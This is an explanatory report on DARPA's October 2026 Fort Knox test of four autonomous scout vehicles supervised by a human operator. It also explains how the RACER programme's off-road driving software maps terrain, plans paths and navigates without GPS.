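# DARPA's test of four autonomous ground robots at Fort Knox

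## What DARPA tested at Fort Knox in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Defense Department, sent four self-driving vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, an Army post in Kentucky, to search for simulated enemy targets. The vehicles detected possible targets with their own sensors. A human operator supervised all four and kept the decision to attack. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, from Tom's Hardware, includes DARPA's video of the event, titled "First-ever space-to-tactical ground autonomy experiment of its kind". "Space" refers to the satellite images that provided the starting point for the search.

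DARPA, a US government agency, pays companies and universities to work on a problem for a few years, and the armed services then decide whether to develop and buy the results. Its experiments therefore come early in a military machine's development. The Fort Knox experiment was a proof of concept, a trial of whether an arrangement can work at all, and armies normally want much more testing before they give equipment to soldiers.

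Much of what the vehicles did built on earlier work. The driving came from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), an off-road programme that began in 2021 and was already near its end in January, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). Robots had worked in teams even earlier. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) records six field experiments with swarms of autonomous air and ground vehicles, the last of them at Fort Campbell. Armies have also planned ground operations from satellite pictures for decades. If the Fort Knox test was a first, it was the first to combine these things, linking a satellite image to a group of vehicles that could drive to the place and look. The claim is hard to check more closely because the video's title qualifies it with the words "of its kind".

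### Driving and attacking as separate kinds of autonomy

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person or a computer may drive it. A person drives many UGVs by remote control, watching video from the vehicle's cameras and sending each turn and stop by radio. Each of these vehicles needs one person's full attention and a good radio link throughout. When a hill blocks the signal or an enemy jams it, the driver can no longer see or steer.

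In autonomous driving, a person gives the vehicle a destination or a task, and software chooses the path. The software reads the sensors and sends electrical signals to the steering, throttle and brakes through drive-by-wire controls. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said soldiers assign the Fort Knox vehicles a task, which they carry out without anyone steering by hand, according to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of foreign reports. This allows one person, at least in principle, to look after several vehicles.

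A weapon attacks autonomously when, once someone has switched it on, it selects and strikes a target with no further human decision. A vehicle can move autonomously without attacking autonomously, and vice versa. A self-driving truck may carry only food, while a remotely controlled vehicle could have a gun that fires automatically at whatever its sensors pick out. According to Gregory, as reported by 商傳媒, DARPA's robots at Fort Knox did all the moving and detecting by themselves but would not fire until a person gave the order.

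Detection is close to that line because an operator who approves every attack still depends on software to identify possible targets, and cannot approve or refuse a target that the software has missed.

### The run on St. Vith Range

The fullest account in English is *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), an article for the military news site Task & Purpose. The following sequence comes from that article and the Taiwanese summary.

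The operator received a satellite image showing a simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. One vehicle climbed a hill, scanning the ground around it, while the other three waited behind. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. According to 商傳媒, it then waited for instructions. Two of the waiting vehicles moved forward to support it. The run ended with a simulated rocket strike, under human control, on a target about 300 yards (275 metres) away.

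Neither narrative gives the fourth vehicle a role. It may have stayed in reserve or carried the simulated rocket, since neither narrative identifies the launcher. It is also unclear whether the lead vehicle's find and the rocket's target were the same object. Campbell and Slayton write of "a potential target" on the hill and then of "a target" for the rocket. These were probably the same object. If so, that would show that the search produced the information for the strike.

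The subheading of the Task & Purpose article credits the robots with coordinating a simulated attack. But if the lead vehicle stopped to wait for orders, the operator may have sent the two supporting vehicles forward, and the coordination would then have been at least partly human. The movements that observers saw on the range fit both accounts.

The two accounts agree on the main facts, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. The Taiwanese summary appeared on 26 October, more than a day before Campbell and Slayton's article, so it must be based on an earlier report. Both accounts probably draw largely on official material, including the photographs Eric Pilgrim took at the event, though Campbell and Slayton also interviewed Gregory.

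### What the vehicles carried

A vehicle's payload is the equipment it carries for its task rather than for driving. The caption of one of Pilgrim's photographs in Campbell and Slayton's article lists "sensing, kinetic, and non-kinetic payloads" on the four vehicles. Sensing payloads, such as a camera on a mast, gather information. Kinetic payloads, such as rockets, act by physical force. Non-kinetic payloads act on the enemy by other means, such as jamming radio signals.

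The published accounts identify only some of the payloads on this list. The lead vehicle carried a small drone that, according to 商傳媒, could inspect a target or carry munitions, so it could count as a sensing or a kinetic payload depending on its load. The simulated rocket represented a kinetic payload. The accounts do not identify the non-kinetic equipment, and calling it a jammer would be a guess. None of the reported steps of the run depended on that equipment.

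A drone is useful on such a vehicle because it can see behind hedges and over crests that block a camera close to the ground, while the vehicle stays in cover. The US military also used this pairing elsewhere that year. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) shows an autonomous ground vehicle with a tethered quadcopter at Arcane Thunder 26, an exercise at Fort Irwin.

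The vehicles are not weapons in themselves, because their payloads can be swapped. DARPA also sees possible uses in moving food and ammunition and helping to evacuate the wounded. Those jobs would depend just as much on the driving software but hardly at all on the software for finding targets.

### Why European Command asked for it

The request came from US European Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in Europe. It wanted to explore whether autonomous vehicles could move ahead of troops and locate enemy forces. Scouts have always done this at great risk, because they may discover the enemy's position by coming under fire. Sending a UGV ahead moves that risk from a person to a machine. It may also give the soldiers behind it more time to decide what to do. According to 商傳媒, the experiment's aims included early warning and decision support.

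Gregory told Campbell and Slayton that the team had looked at how a unit might deploy such vehicles in a theatre like Europe "to discover potential operational value and relevant technical challenges". His description suggests that DARPA and European Command were still asking whether the idea was useful, and expected to find problems with it.

DARPA chose Fort Knox partly because its terrain could stand in for conditions that American forces might meet in Europe. Slopes and soft soil limit where a vehicle can drive, and hills and trees limit how far its sensors can see. In a European war, the vehicles would also face radio jamming, enemy drones and civilians on the roads, but the accounts of the October run describe none of these.

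### Where the accounts differ

Tom's Hardware reported on 15 November that the request came from "European allies". The other two accounts, which are more reliable on this point, name European Command, an American headquarters. Gregory also used its abbreviation, EUCOM, when he spoke of the theatre. Nothing else in the reporting suggests that foreign governments asked the United States for this capability.

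There is similar confusion over whose test it was. Task & Purpose put the Army in its headline, although Campbell and Slayton trace the vehicles to DARPA in the text. The test was a DARPA experiment on an Army range, and DARPA is a Defense Department agency outside the Army. It was also separate from GroundBreaker 1, a joint UGV demonstration that, as Harper reported in August, the Defense Department had planned for mid-October at Camp Grafton in North Dakota. Later reports could easily confuse the two events because they were so close in date and subject.

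The most serious discrepancy is over whether live ammunition was used. A caption under a photograph of Gregory in the Task & Purpose article includes the phrase "live fire exercise", which in military usage means an exercise with real ammunition. Yet Campbell and Slayton describe the rocket strike as simulated, and so does the Taiwanese summary. Perhaps the team launched an inert practice rocket and the caption writer used the term loosely, or perhaps something else was fired on the range that day. "Simulated" is the safer word because it comes from the two descriptions of the strike itself, whereas the caption covers the event in general. If the rocket was simulated, the "hit" may simply have been scripted, and it is not evidence that the system can aim.

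Campbell and Slayton say the system allows an operator to launch an "explosive drone", and they mention the simulated rocket when describing what happened on 15 October, so the two details need not conflict. Neither account suggests that anyone launched an armed drone during the run.

The accounts differ on how the satellite image was used, which matters for judging how much the machines did. 商傳媒 reports that the image went to the operator, who then directed the robots. Campbell and Slayton write that satellite imagery guided the vehicle and helped the system locate potential targets. They may be describing the same process more briefly, or they may mean that software took a location from the image and passed it directly to the vehicle, which would be a much larger technical step.

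DARPA's blog post, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes the vehicles as working "as a team" and moving "in search of enemy forces". The phrase "pack hunting" comes from the Tom's Hardware headline. The word "hunting" may be official, since it also appears in the caption that mentions "live fire", which may have been supplied with the photograph. "Pack" is misleading because it suggests several animals closing on their prey together, whereas at Fort Knox one vehicle scouted ahead and the others waited until it had found something. The headline also says the four vehicles engage the threats, and only the line beneath it explains that an operator must approve any engagement, meaning any attack, real or simulated.

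### Results that DARPA has not published

DARPA has released a story and pictures but no measurements, and it has not said how many runs or failures there were. Without those numbers, the successful run is very little evidence of reliability. Even if the system succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts, a team that could try many times and film the best attempt would very probably end up with a good video. Ten successes in ten attempts would still leave a good deal of doubt, because a system that fails about one time in four has a 5 per cent chance of producing that record. There is no sign that DARPA selected a lucky run, but the published material would not show it if it had.

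Detection rates are also missing. Readers would need both the share of targets on the range that the software found and the number of false alarms, or reports of a target where there was none. Software can do well on one measure at the expense of the other; if it stopped the vehicle at every bush, it would miss few targets but raise many false alarms. It would also help to know what the targets were, because a full-sized mock-up of a tank on an open slope is easier to find than a soldier under a camouflage net.

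The last large gap in the accounts is how often people intervened. On a test range, people may take over the steering when a vehicle gets stuck, restart a program, or stop everything for safety. These interventions are normal in an experiment, but in battle each would cause delay or deaths. Their number also determines how many people the system needs. Using one operator for four vehicles reduces staffing only if the vehicles seldom need help. The accounts do not establish whether the operator worked alone or had engineers standing by, or whether the operator was a soldier. DARPA planned further tests for December to collect soldiers' views of the vehicles.

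## How the vehicles drive themselves across open country

The driving is the best documented part of the Fort Knox system because researchers in the RACER programme published papers on how their software worked and where it failed. The vehicles at Fort Knox may have run newer software than the papers describe, but it probably followed much the same steps.

### Why open country is harder than a road

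Roads are built to be hard and nearly flat, with painted edges, so a self-driving car mainly has to recognise lanes, signs and traffic. Off the road, a vehicle also has to judge whether it can cross the ground ahead. In *RoadRunner*, a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the university ETH Zurich, Frey, Patel and colleagues (2024) point out that this depends on how steep, stiff and slippery the ground is, and on what the particular vehicle can climb over at its current speed.

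Terrain can look safer or more dangerous than it is. *TerrainNet* (Meng, Hatch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of Washington's RACER team, gives the examples of tall grass, which looks like an obstacle though a vehicle can drive through it, and a large puddle, which looks like flat ground but may be dangerous. Grass can also hide a rock or a fallen tree.

Ditches are difficult because sensors detect them late. Suppose a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses, is mounted 2 metres above the ground on a vehicle approaching a ditch 1 metre wide. From 20 metres away, the lidar can detect only the top 10 centimetres of the ditch's far wall because the near edge blocks the rest. From 5 metres away, it can detect the top 40 centimetres. Until the vehicle is close, a shallow rut and a trench that would wreck it give nearly the same readings. Hill crests cause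 a similar problem because they hide the ground behind them.

DARPA (2020) said it started RACER because existing vehicles could handle rough ground, but their software could not respond to changing conditions fast enough to keep up with soldiers. *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (NREC, 2022) names two earlier DARPA-funded projects at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre as foundations for RACER. The best-known forerunner was the Grand Challenge, DARPA's desert race for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005. According to Frey and colleagues, its leading teams followed carefully planned routes under GPS guidance, which a scout in enemy territory could not count on.

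### The vehicle that every team used

DARPA chose three teams in October 2021, from Carnegie Mellon, JPL and the University of Washington, and gave each the same kind of vehicle. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) describes it as a Polaris RZR, a commercial off-road buggy, with drive-by-wire controls and roll protection. Each vehicle carries several lidars, pairs of cameras that judge depth as two eyes do, infrared cameras, radar, inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and computers in a shockproof box. Because the hardware is identical, differences between the teams' results would come mostly from their software.

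The sensors produced four terabytes of data an hour. DARPA also recorded over 100 terabytes across more than 500 kilometres of ground in the Mid-Atlantic states and on the West Coast, and shared the recordings with the teams. Software that learns from examples needs such recordings because nobody can write rules for every kind of bush. The agency also paid two companies, Duality Robotics and Intel Federal, to build simulated landscapes where the teams could test their programs before risking a vehicle.

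### From laser points to a map of risk

An autonomy stack is the set of programs and trained models that turns sensor readings into driving decisions. Frey and colleagues describe JPL's stack, X-Racer, in enough detail to trace how it processes a sensor reading.

The software first works out how the vehicle has moved by combining data from the inertial sensors with successive lidar scans. Meanwhile, a trained model labels each part of the pictures from four cameras as trail, ground, vegetation, rock, sky and so on. The model learned from pictures, many of which people had labeled. The software then removes lidar points that come from dust or the vehicle's own body, and gives each remaining point the label of the matching spot in the picture.

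The software places these labelled points in a three-dimensional grid of 20-centimetre cubes. The grid is 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 30 metres high, and it stays centred on the vehicle, so it reaches 50 metres ahead. To estimate the shape of the ground, the software takes the lowest filled cube in each column and applies rules to guess where the soil lies beneath any plants. It can ignore branches more than 2.5 metres up so that the vehicle can drive under a tree.

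The last step converts the terrain's shape and labels into a risk score from 0 (safe to cross) to 1 (unsafe). The score accounts for slope, roughness, holes, and hard and soft obstacles. Where the evidence is uncertain, the software uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst part of the range of possible outcomes, instead of the average estimate of the risk. A patch that is probably fine but might contain a boulder therefore gets a higher score than one that is certainly a little bumpy.

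The whole sequence took more than half a second. Frey and colleagues cut this to about 140 milliseconds by training a single neural network, RoadRunner, to produce the finished map directly from camera and lidar data. Its successor, described in *RoadRunner M&M* (2024), took about 100 milliseconds.

When a vehicle is still 40 metres from a cactus, X-Racer has few laser points on it and may map it incorrectly. A few seconds later, the vehicle has passed close by and the map is much better. To train RoadRunner, the researchers combined the maps from 60 seconds of driving and taught the network to predict that combined map from the earlier, distant view, so nobody had to label the ground by hand.

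On test drives in a different part of the same region of California, this roughly halved the average error in the risk estimates. RoadRunner found 30 per cent of the dangerous patches in the combined map, slightly fewer than X-Racer's 32 per cent, but 41 per cent of its warnings were correct, compared with 22 per cent of X-Racer's. These figures cover the entire 100-metre square, including ground that no sensor could see at the time, and both systems do better close to the vehicle. The comparison is limited because X-Racer produced the map used as the right answer, so any hazard it never detects counts as safe. Frey and colleagues mention wire fences, which the lidars miss and software easily misreads in pictures. This is a problem for a vehicle that might have to cross European farmland.

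The Washington team tried to avoid using lidar on the moving vehicle. Cameras are cheaper, and dust and snow affect them less. Meng and colleagues also note that observers can detect lidar's laser light, which matters for a scout vehicle meant to stay hidden. Their network, TerrainNet, stores two layers for each patch of terrain, one for the ground and one for anything overhanging it. It also records plant height, so that a small bush counts as less of an obstacle than a large one.

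TerrainNet identified broad surfaces far better than small objects. The researchers scored it by dividing the area where its label and the true label overlapped by the total area that either covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Its best version scored 0.93 on grass, 0.28 on rocks and 0.19 on trees. A low score can result from placing a rock slightly wrong or from missing it, and either mistake matters for driving. Meng and colleagues warn that the network may overlook small rocks that could disable the vehicle.

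### Guessing at ground out of sight

Sensors can't measure the ground behind bushes or beyond hill crests, so a map made only from their measurements has gaps. TerrainNet, a neural network, fills these gaps using what it learned from recorded drives about the terrain usually found in such places. The simplest alternative is to draw a smooth surface between the edges of each gap. In one comparison, TerrainNet predicted a hidden hill crest and the level ground behind thick vegetation, while smoothing produced a flattened hill and a bumpy field. On a later test drive, TerrainNet predicted a steep descent before the slope came into view, and the vehicle slowed down.

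DARPA considers this kind of perception RACER's most important achievement and compares it to how a driver on a country road does not brake at the top of a rise, because roads seldom end there.

Predictions about terrain the vehicle cannot see can be dangerously wrong. TerrainNet did not estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, and Meng and colleagues warn that it could predict a ramp on the far side of a cliff. RoadRunner made a milder error of this kind in a valley, where it underestimated a slope that neither cameras nor lidar could see. According to DARPA's January 2026 description, the newer software becomes more cautious when information is missing or something looks out of place. That would be the right remedy, but the agency published no figures on how often the software becomes cautious in time.

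### How the planner chooses a path

The software uses a map of the ground and a goal to produce steering, throttle and brake commands. The JPL and Washington teams both did this with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which amounts to very fast trial and error in simulation.

The planner starts from its current plan and makes many copies, each with random changes to the steering and speed. It uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to work out where each copy would lead over the next few seconds, and adds up the cost of the ground along the way. Meng and colleagues simulated 3,000 paths at every step. The planner then blends them, giving cheaper paths more influence:

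$$w_k=\frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}},\qquad u_t=\sum_k w_k\,u_t^{(k)}$$

Here $S_k$ is the total cost of path $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. At time $t$, $u_t^{(k)}$ is the command from path $k$, and $u_t$ is the command in the new plan. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours low-cost paths. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) gives the theory behind this weighting and adds a term that corrects for how the planner samples paths.

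When $\lambda$ is 2, three paths with costs of 10, 12 and 20 get weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If the first path steers 5 degrees left, the second 3 degrees left and the third 10 degrees right, the blended command is about 4.4 degrees left.

Blending fails when half the good paths pass to the left of a tree and half to the right, because their average runs into the trunk. In practice, most new paths lie close to the previous plan, which usually passes to one side already. But the old plan can be a poor guide after a bump throws the vehicle off course, so the 2017 method also includes some paths that are not based on it, and the planner can start afresh from those.

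X-Racer plans 5 seconds ahead and makes a new plan 30 times a second, so the vehicle follows only the beginning of each plan. At 25 mph, the vehicle moves about 37 centimetres between plans, so it can correct a poor choice quickly if the map is right.

Much depends on what the planner counts as a cost. For their test on a real vehicle, Meng and colleagues added the remaining distance to the goal at each moment to this terrain cost:

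$$M=v^2c_{\text{ground}}+C_{\text{lethal}}\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|\kappa v^2+g\sin\theta|}{\cos\theta}>\delta\right]$$

The first part is the cost of the ground type, $c_{\text{ground}}$, times the square of the speed $v$. Halving the speed cuts this cost to a quarter at each moment, but the vehicle spends twice as long in the bush, so the total for crossing it falls by half. This makes the planner more likely to go through bushes slowly.

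The second part is a very large penalty, $C_{\text{lethal}}$, which applies only when the risk of rolling over exceeds a limit $\delta$. That risk depends on the vehicle's speed, how sharply it turns ($\kappa$, or 1 divided by the radius of the turn), gravity $g$, and the sideways tilt $\theta$. Suppose a vehicle crossing a 10-degree side slope at 7 m/s, about 16 mph, starts a turn with a 20-metre radius. If it turns uphill, the turn and the slope both push it towards the downhill side, and the risk value is about 4.2 m/s². If it turns downhill, the two effects partly cancel, and the value is about 0.8 m/s². At twice the speed, the value for the uphill turn is 11.7 m/s².

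That formula treats the ground under the vehicle as a smooth slope. JPL's team used a more detailed model, trained on driving data to predict how the vehicle responds to different ground. *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024) explains how the model looks up the height and appearance of the terrain at each wheel along every simulated path.

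Rough ground can tip a vehicle in ways that many planners do not predict. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) write that autonomous vehicles still cannot drive safely off-road at high speed, because existing methods either miss such rollovers or run too slowly. Their own planner lets a tyre leave the ground if the vehicle will not roll over, and it had fewer rollovers than a leading alternative. Two months earlier, DARPA had described RACER's software as working at "mission-relevant speeds". Both statements can be true only because DARPA did not specify those speeds. Baxter and colleagues were concerned with a vehicle's physical limits, while a scouting mission may demand much less.

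### Why sight limits speed

A vehicle that cannot stop within the distance it can see is relying on luck. Its stopping distance has two parts, the ground it covers before the brakes act and the ground it covers while braking:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the delay $t$ is half a second, about what X-Racer needed to turn a sensor reading into a risk map, and the deceleration $a$ is 4 m/s², a plausible figure for loose ground. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the vehicle travels 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 15.7 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. At 10 mph it needs about 5 metres to stop. Going two and a half times as fast makes the stopping distance more than four times as long because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

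Faster software shortens only the distance a vehicle travels before it starts braking. Cutting the delay from half a second to RoadRunner's 140 milliseconds saves about 4 metres at 25 mph. A 10-degree downhill slope adds more than that, because gravity cancels over 40 per cent of the braking. With the half-second delay, the stopping distance on that slope is 33 metres.

A vehicle's safe speed depends on how far away the software recognises a hazard, which may be much less than the lidar's range. If X-Racer recognised every danger at the edge of its map, 50 metres ahead, a vehicle with a half-second delay could in theory drive at about 40 mph on level ground and still stop in time. If it recognised a ditch only from 10 metres away, the safe speed would be about 16 mph. A vehicle can sometimes swerve instead of stopping, but the rollover penalty is meant to prevent sharp turns at speed.

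Real drives fall within this range. JPL's buggy, using maps from both RoadRunner M&M and X-Racer, finished a 400-metre course in a dry riverbed in Pasadena at up to 12 m/s (27 mph). Meng and colleagues drove their vehicle 1.1 kilometres over steep, snow-covered ground, where it reached 7 m/s but averaged 3.2 m/s (about 7 mph).

### Routes longer than the map

A vehicle whose only planner uses a 50-metre map can avoid a tree and still drive into a dead end, so it needs a second planner that works over kilometres and passes waypoints to the first.

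Such a route can be planned from overhead images. Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Trailblazer*, turned satellite images and lidar data into a map that scores how suitable the ground is for driving. The software learned the scores from routes that experts had chosen, so no one had to set them by hand for each type of terrain. A later project, *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), used a learned map of this kind to find several of the best-scoring routes between two points. Its field tests covered a levee and a site of more than 9 square kilometres with woods, lakes and a quarry. If the map is out of date and the first route is blocked, the vehicle can try another.

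Jason M. Gregory, who co-wrote *Trailblazer*, is probably the same Jason Gregory who spoke for DARPA at Fort Knox. The team there had a satellite image, and it would have been technically possible to plan a route from it. It is unclear from accounts of the run whether the team used the image for anything other than locating the threat.

A vehicle can also look further with its own cameras. *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (2025) builds on the observation that a person watching a robot's video can usually tell which way to go without a map. The system scores directions in the camera image by how passable the distant ground appears, and steers the local planner towards a good one. Its developers tested it on drives of more than a kilometre with a four-legged robot and with RACER's heavy tracked vehicle. The cameras show the current state of the ground, which an old satellite image may not, but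 they cannot show what is behind the next hill.

### Driving without GPS

GPS signals are weak enough for an enemy to jam. DARPA says RACER's software does not depend on GPS or on routes mapped in advance. *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, an article in the satellite navigation trade magazine Inside GNSS, presents this as the programme's main interest for its readers.

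Avoiding obstacles does not require GPS. The local map moves with the vehicle, so the planner needs only a rock's position relative to the vehicle, such as 12 metres ahead and slightly to the left. Reaching a distant place without GPS is harder because the vehicle has to add up its own movements from a known starting point, and small errors accumulate. If the errors came to 1 per cent of the distance, a vehicle would be 120 metres off after 12 kilometres, enough to put it on the wrong side of a ridge. DARPA has not published the actual figure for RACER.

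Poor ground makes the errors worse. On the snow run, people had to intervene twice. Meng and colleagues attribute this mainly to wheel slip, which caused errors in the software's estimate of how far the vehicle had gone. The researchers had also used GPS to mark a nearby fence as off limits.

Soldiers who later trained with a RACER vehicle at Fort Hood in Texas still used GPS coordinates. A combat engineer says in the Army news article *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026) that the operator usually sets a GPS point and the vehicle drives there by itself. This neither supports nor contradicts DARPA's claim, since a vehicle can aim for a coordinate with or without receiving a satellite signal on the way. A convincing test would jam GPS for a whole drive and measure how far from its goal the vehicle ended up.

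### The test record from 2022 to 2025

The first RACER experiment took place in March and April 2022 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. The teams made more than 40 runs of about 2 miles each and reached just under 20 mph, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). They had the most trouble identifying obstacles at higher speeds, especially telling those that could cripple the vehicle from those it could safely hit. A second experiment followed that September at Camp Roberts, California, where the teams also faced bigger hills, slippery descents and ditches.

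By March 2023 the teams were back at Fort Irwin with 12 vehicles, and for the first time some ran with nobody on board while a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles each, totaling 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph. Speeds peaked at about 25 mph. The runs were at least twice as long as in the first experiment, but the top speed was only about a quarter higher.

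DARPA's stated minimum was to match a human driver off-road. The common vehicles were supposed to allow that comparison, but the March 2023 account gives no human times for the same courses. It also reports fewer interventions than before without giving the number, which the Fort Knox accounts omit too.

The next experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of the software because the two remaining teams had no practice runs there and had not seen the area or any data from it. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles among trees, ditches and creek crossings. The vehicles drove over 150 miles in total with nobody on board, at up to 30 mph, and did equally well at night. Washington and JPL led the two teams, each with partners, and Carnegie Mellon was no longer among them. DARPA had asked for twice the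 average speed of the first phase, but this time it published only the maximum speed.

The same experiment introduced the RACER Heavy Platform, a tracked vehicle that weighs 12 tons and is 20 feet long, compared with 2 tons and 11 feet for the buggy. Unlike the buggy, it turns by driving one track faster than the other. A planner has to simulate each vehicle correctly, so engineers had to adapt the software for the heavy one. At first the heavy vehicle drove in a simpler mode than the buggies, following a set route. It covered over 30 miles this way while engineers tested its controls and gathered data.

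In Texas, DARPA also began work on tactics. Its engineers asked soldiers how they choose a route when an enemy may be watching, so that the software could account for this as well as ground conditions. The easiest route to drive may run along an open skyline, where a scout would be exposed.

By the autumn of 2025, the programme had moved on to trials with Army units. In October, the 36th Engineer Brigade used the heavy vehicle at Fort Hood to carry a mine-clearing line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield to blast a lane. The vehicle carried the 1,000-pound load over rugged ground to the firing point. The Army's video of the exercise, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (U.S. Air Force, 2025), calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous", while DARPA says the vehicles in its autumn tests drove without human intervention. Both descriptions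 may be accurate if the vehicle drove itself between points that soldiers had set, while people controlled the charge.

In November, the reconnaissance squadron of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the buggies in a mock battle at Fort Irwin, where the regiment played the enemy. The soldiers fitted them with surveillance equipment and sent them on long-range scouting missions. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, talked about replacing human scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA did not report how far the vehicles went in the exercise, how many came back or what they found. A sergeant first class in the regiment praised the system, which is some evidence that it was usable, but his comments appeared in DARPA's own publicity.

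These trials most closely resembled what the vehicles did at Fort Knox eleven months later, but they produced the fewest published numbers. As a result, the record documents how far and how fast the buggies drove in 2022 and 2023 better than how well the later versions served soldiers.

### The claim of retraining in a day

Software trained on one landscape may do badly in another. Young says that earlier systems needed weeks of retraining to adapt to new ground, and that RACER's can adapt in a day. This would matter a great deal to an army, which cannot choose where it will fight and may have little time to collect data there.

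DARPA published no measurements with the claim. It would help to know how much driving the retraining needed, whether people had to label any of it, and how often the vehicle got into trouble before and after. DARPA says its final experiment proved the perception software, but it took place at Fort Irwin, where the programme had already tested in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 Texas test would have been a better demonstration. DARPA let the teams improve their software during the event but gave no figures for the improvement.

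The research papers make a fast turnaround believable. Labelling is slow, and people marked up 6,000 lidar scans for TerrainNet. But RoadRunner's hindsight method needs no labels, and its training data came from less than an hour of driving. A team using that method could plausibly collect data in the morning and have a new model by the next day. TerrainNet had not been trained on snow, so the researchers labelled just 15 snowy scans and adjusted the network before its winter run.

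The quality of such a quickly trained model is less certain. The two interventions on the snow run came within 1.1 kilometres, though the cause was mainly wheel slip. RoadRunner found 90 per cent of the hazardous patches in the drives it had trained on, but only 30 per cent in the test drives elsewhere in the same region. Frey and colleagues attribute this to a small training set and do not expect the network to work immediately in a completely new environment. A day may well be long enough to retrain a model, but no published work shows that soldiers could rely on the result.

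Kentucky's terrain was partly familiar. RACER's shared recordings included some from the Mid-Atlantic states, and Carnegie Mellon had tested in western Pennsylvania, where the woods and hills are similar to Kentucky's. Good driving at Fort Knox would therefore be only modest evidence that the software can adapt to any terrain.

### Why RACER vehicles were still running in October 2026

The four vehicles that Campbell and Slayton describe at Fort Knox came from RACER, which was near its end nine months earlier, in January 2026.

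When a DARPA programme finishes, the machines and software remain. RACER was meant from the start to produce software that others could install on any vehicle with suitable sensors. According to 商傳媒, Gregory described the Fort Knox software as the result of about five years' work, a period that covers the whole of RACER. When European Command asked for an experiment with scouting vehicles, DARPA already had a fleet that could drive itself and could concentrate on how to use it.

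The engineers at Fort Hood were still training with a RACER vehicle in March 2026, and companies that grew out of the research continued to develop the software.

The product was still unfinished when the research programme ended. Army Research Laboratory's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) reports that in 2023 Byron Boots, who led the Washington team, put its prototype at level 5 to 6 on the nine-step scale that US agencies use for technical maturity. At that stage a prototype has worked in realistic conditions but not yet in regular service. The vehicles have improved since then, but the engineers at Fort Hood still kept a hand controller ready and took over when the ground became too narrow or difficult. Their commander, Colonel Justin Pritchard, told Connery that the brigade also had to learn how to repair the vehicles and replace those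 it would lose in combat.

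## How satellite images and onboard sensors find a possible target

Software can drive a vehicle to a hill several kilometres away, but someone still has to choose the hill. At Fort Knox, that choice began with a satellite image of a simulated threat, which the lead vehicle went to investigate. Using one sensor's finding to decide where to point another is called cueing.

A satellite can photograph hundreds of square kilometres in one pass, but it does so from hundreds of kilometres up and drops below the horizon within minutes. A vehicle's camera covers perhaps a few hundred metres of broken ground but can watch it all day. If a satellite image shows where to look, the vehicle does not have to search the whole countryside at 10 miles an hour, and its camera gives the operator a closer and more recent view.

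### What "space-to-tactical" means

In the military, the tactical level means the units that do the fighting, such as a platoon or a group of scout vehicles. Satellite images have usually reached these units late, after analysts at a distant headquarters had studied them. The phrase "space-to-tactical" in the title of DARPA's video suggests that images would go more directly from a satellite to a team on the ground that can act on them.

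The Army has tried to shorten that path since at least 2020, when it held the first Project Convergence, a series of experiments in connecting sensors to weapons. Satellites in low orbit photographed the battleground and sent the pictures to a ground station in Washington state, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). A program there called Prometheus combined the data and picked out targets. The guns were at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The goal of one test was to get from satellites, a drone and ground sensors to a howitzer shot in under 20 seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. Roque's *Lessons learned*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, describes "multiple misfires along the way".

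Defense Advancement's *Scientific Systems’ Software Autonomously Demonstrates Space & Air Assets* describes a later demonstration, held partly at Project Convergence 2022, in which a soldier on foot used a tablet to ask for the location of every vehicle in an area. Software written by Scientific Systems used data from radar satellites and drones to answer the request. The company says that recognition software ran on the data from both, and that some of this software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in images.

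These projects linked satellites to guns, drones and a tablet. None of the accounts describes a driverless ground vehicle going to check a satellite's finding. DARPA's claim that its test was a first is therefore believable if it covers only ground vehicles, as the words "ground autonomy" imply.

### What is public about the satellite image

The published accounts of the Fort Knox run do not name the satellite or its owner. They also do not specify whether it carried a camera or a radar, whether a person or a program found the threat in the image, or how old the image was when the operator received it.

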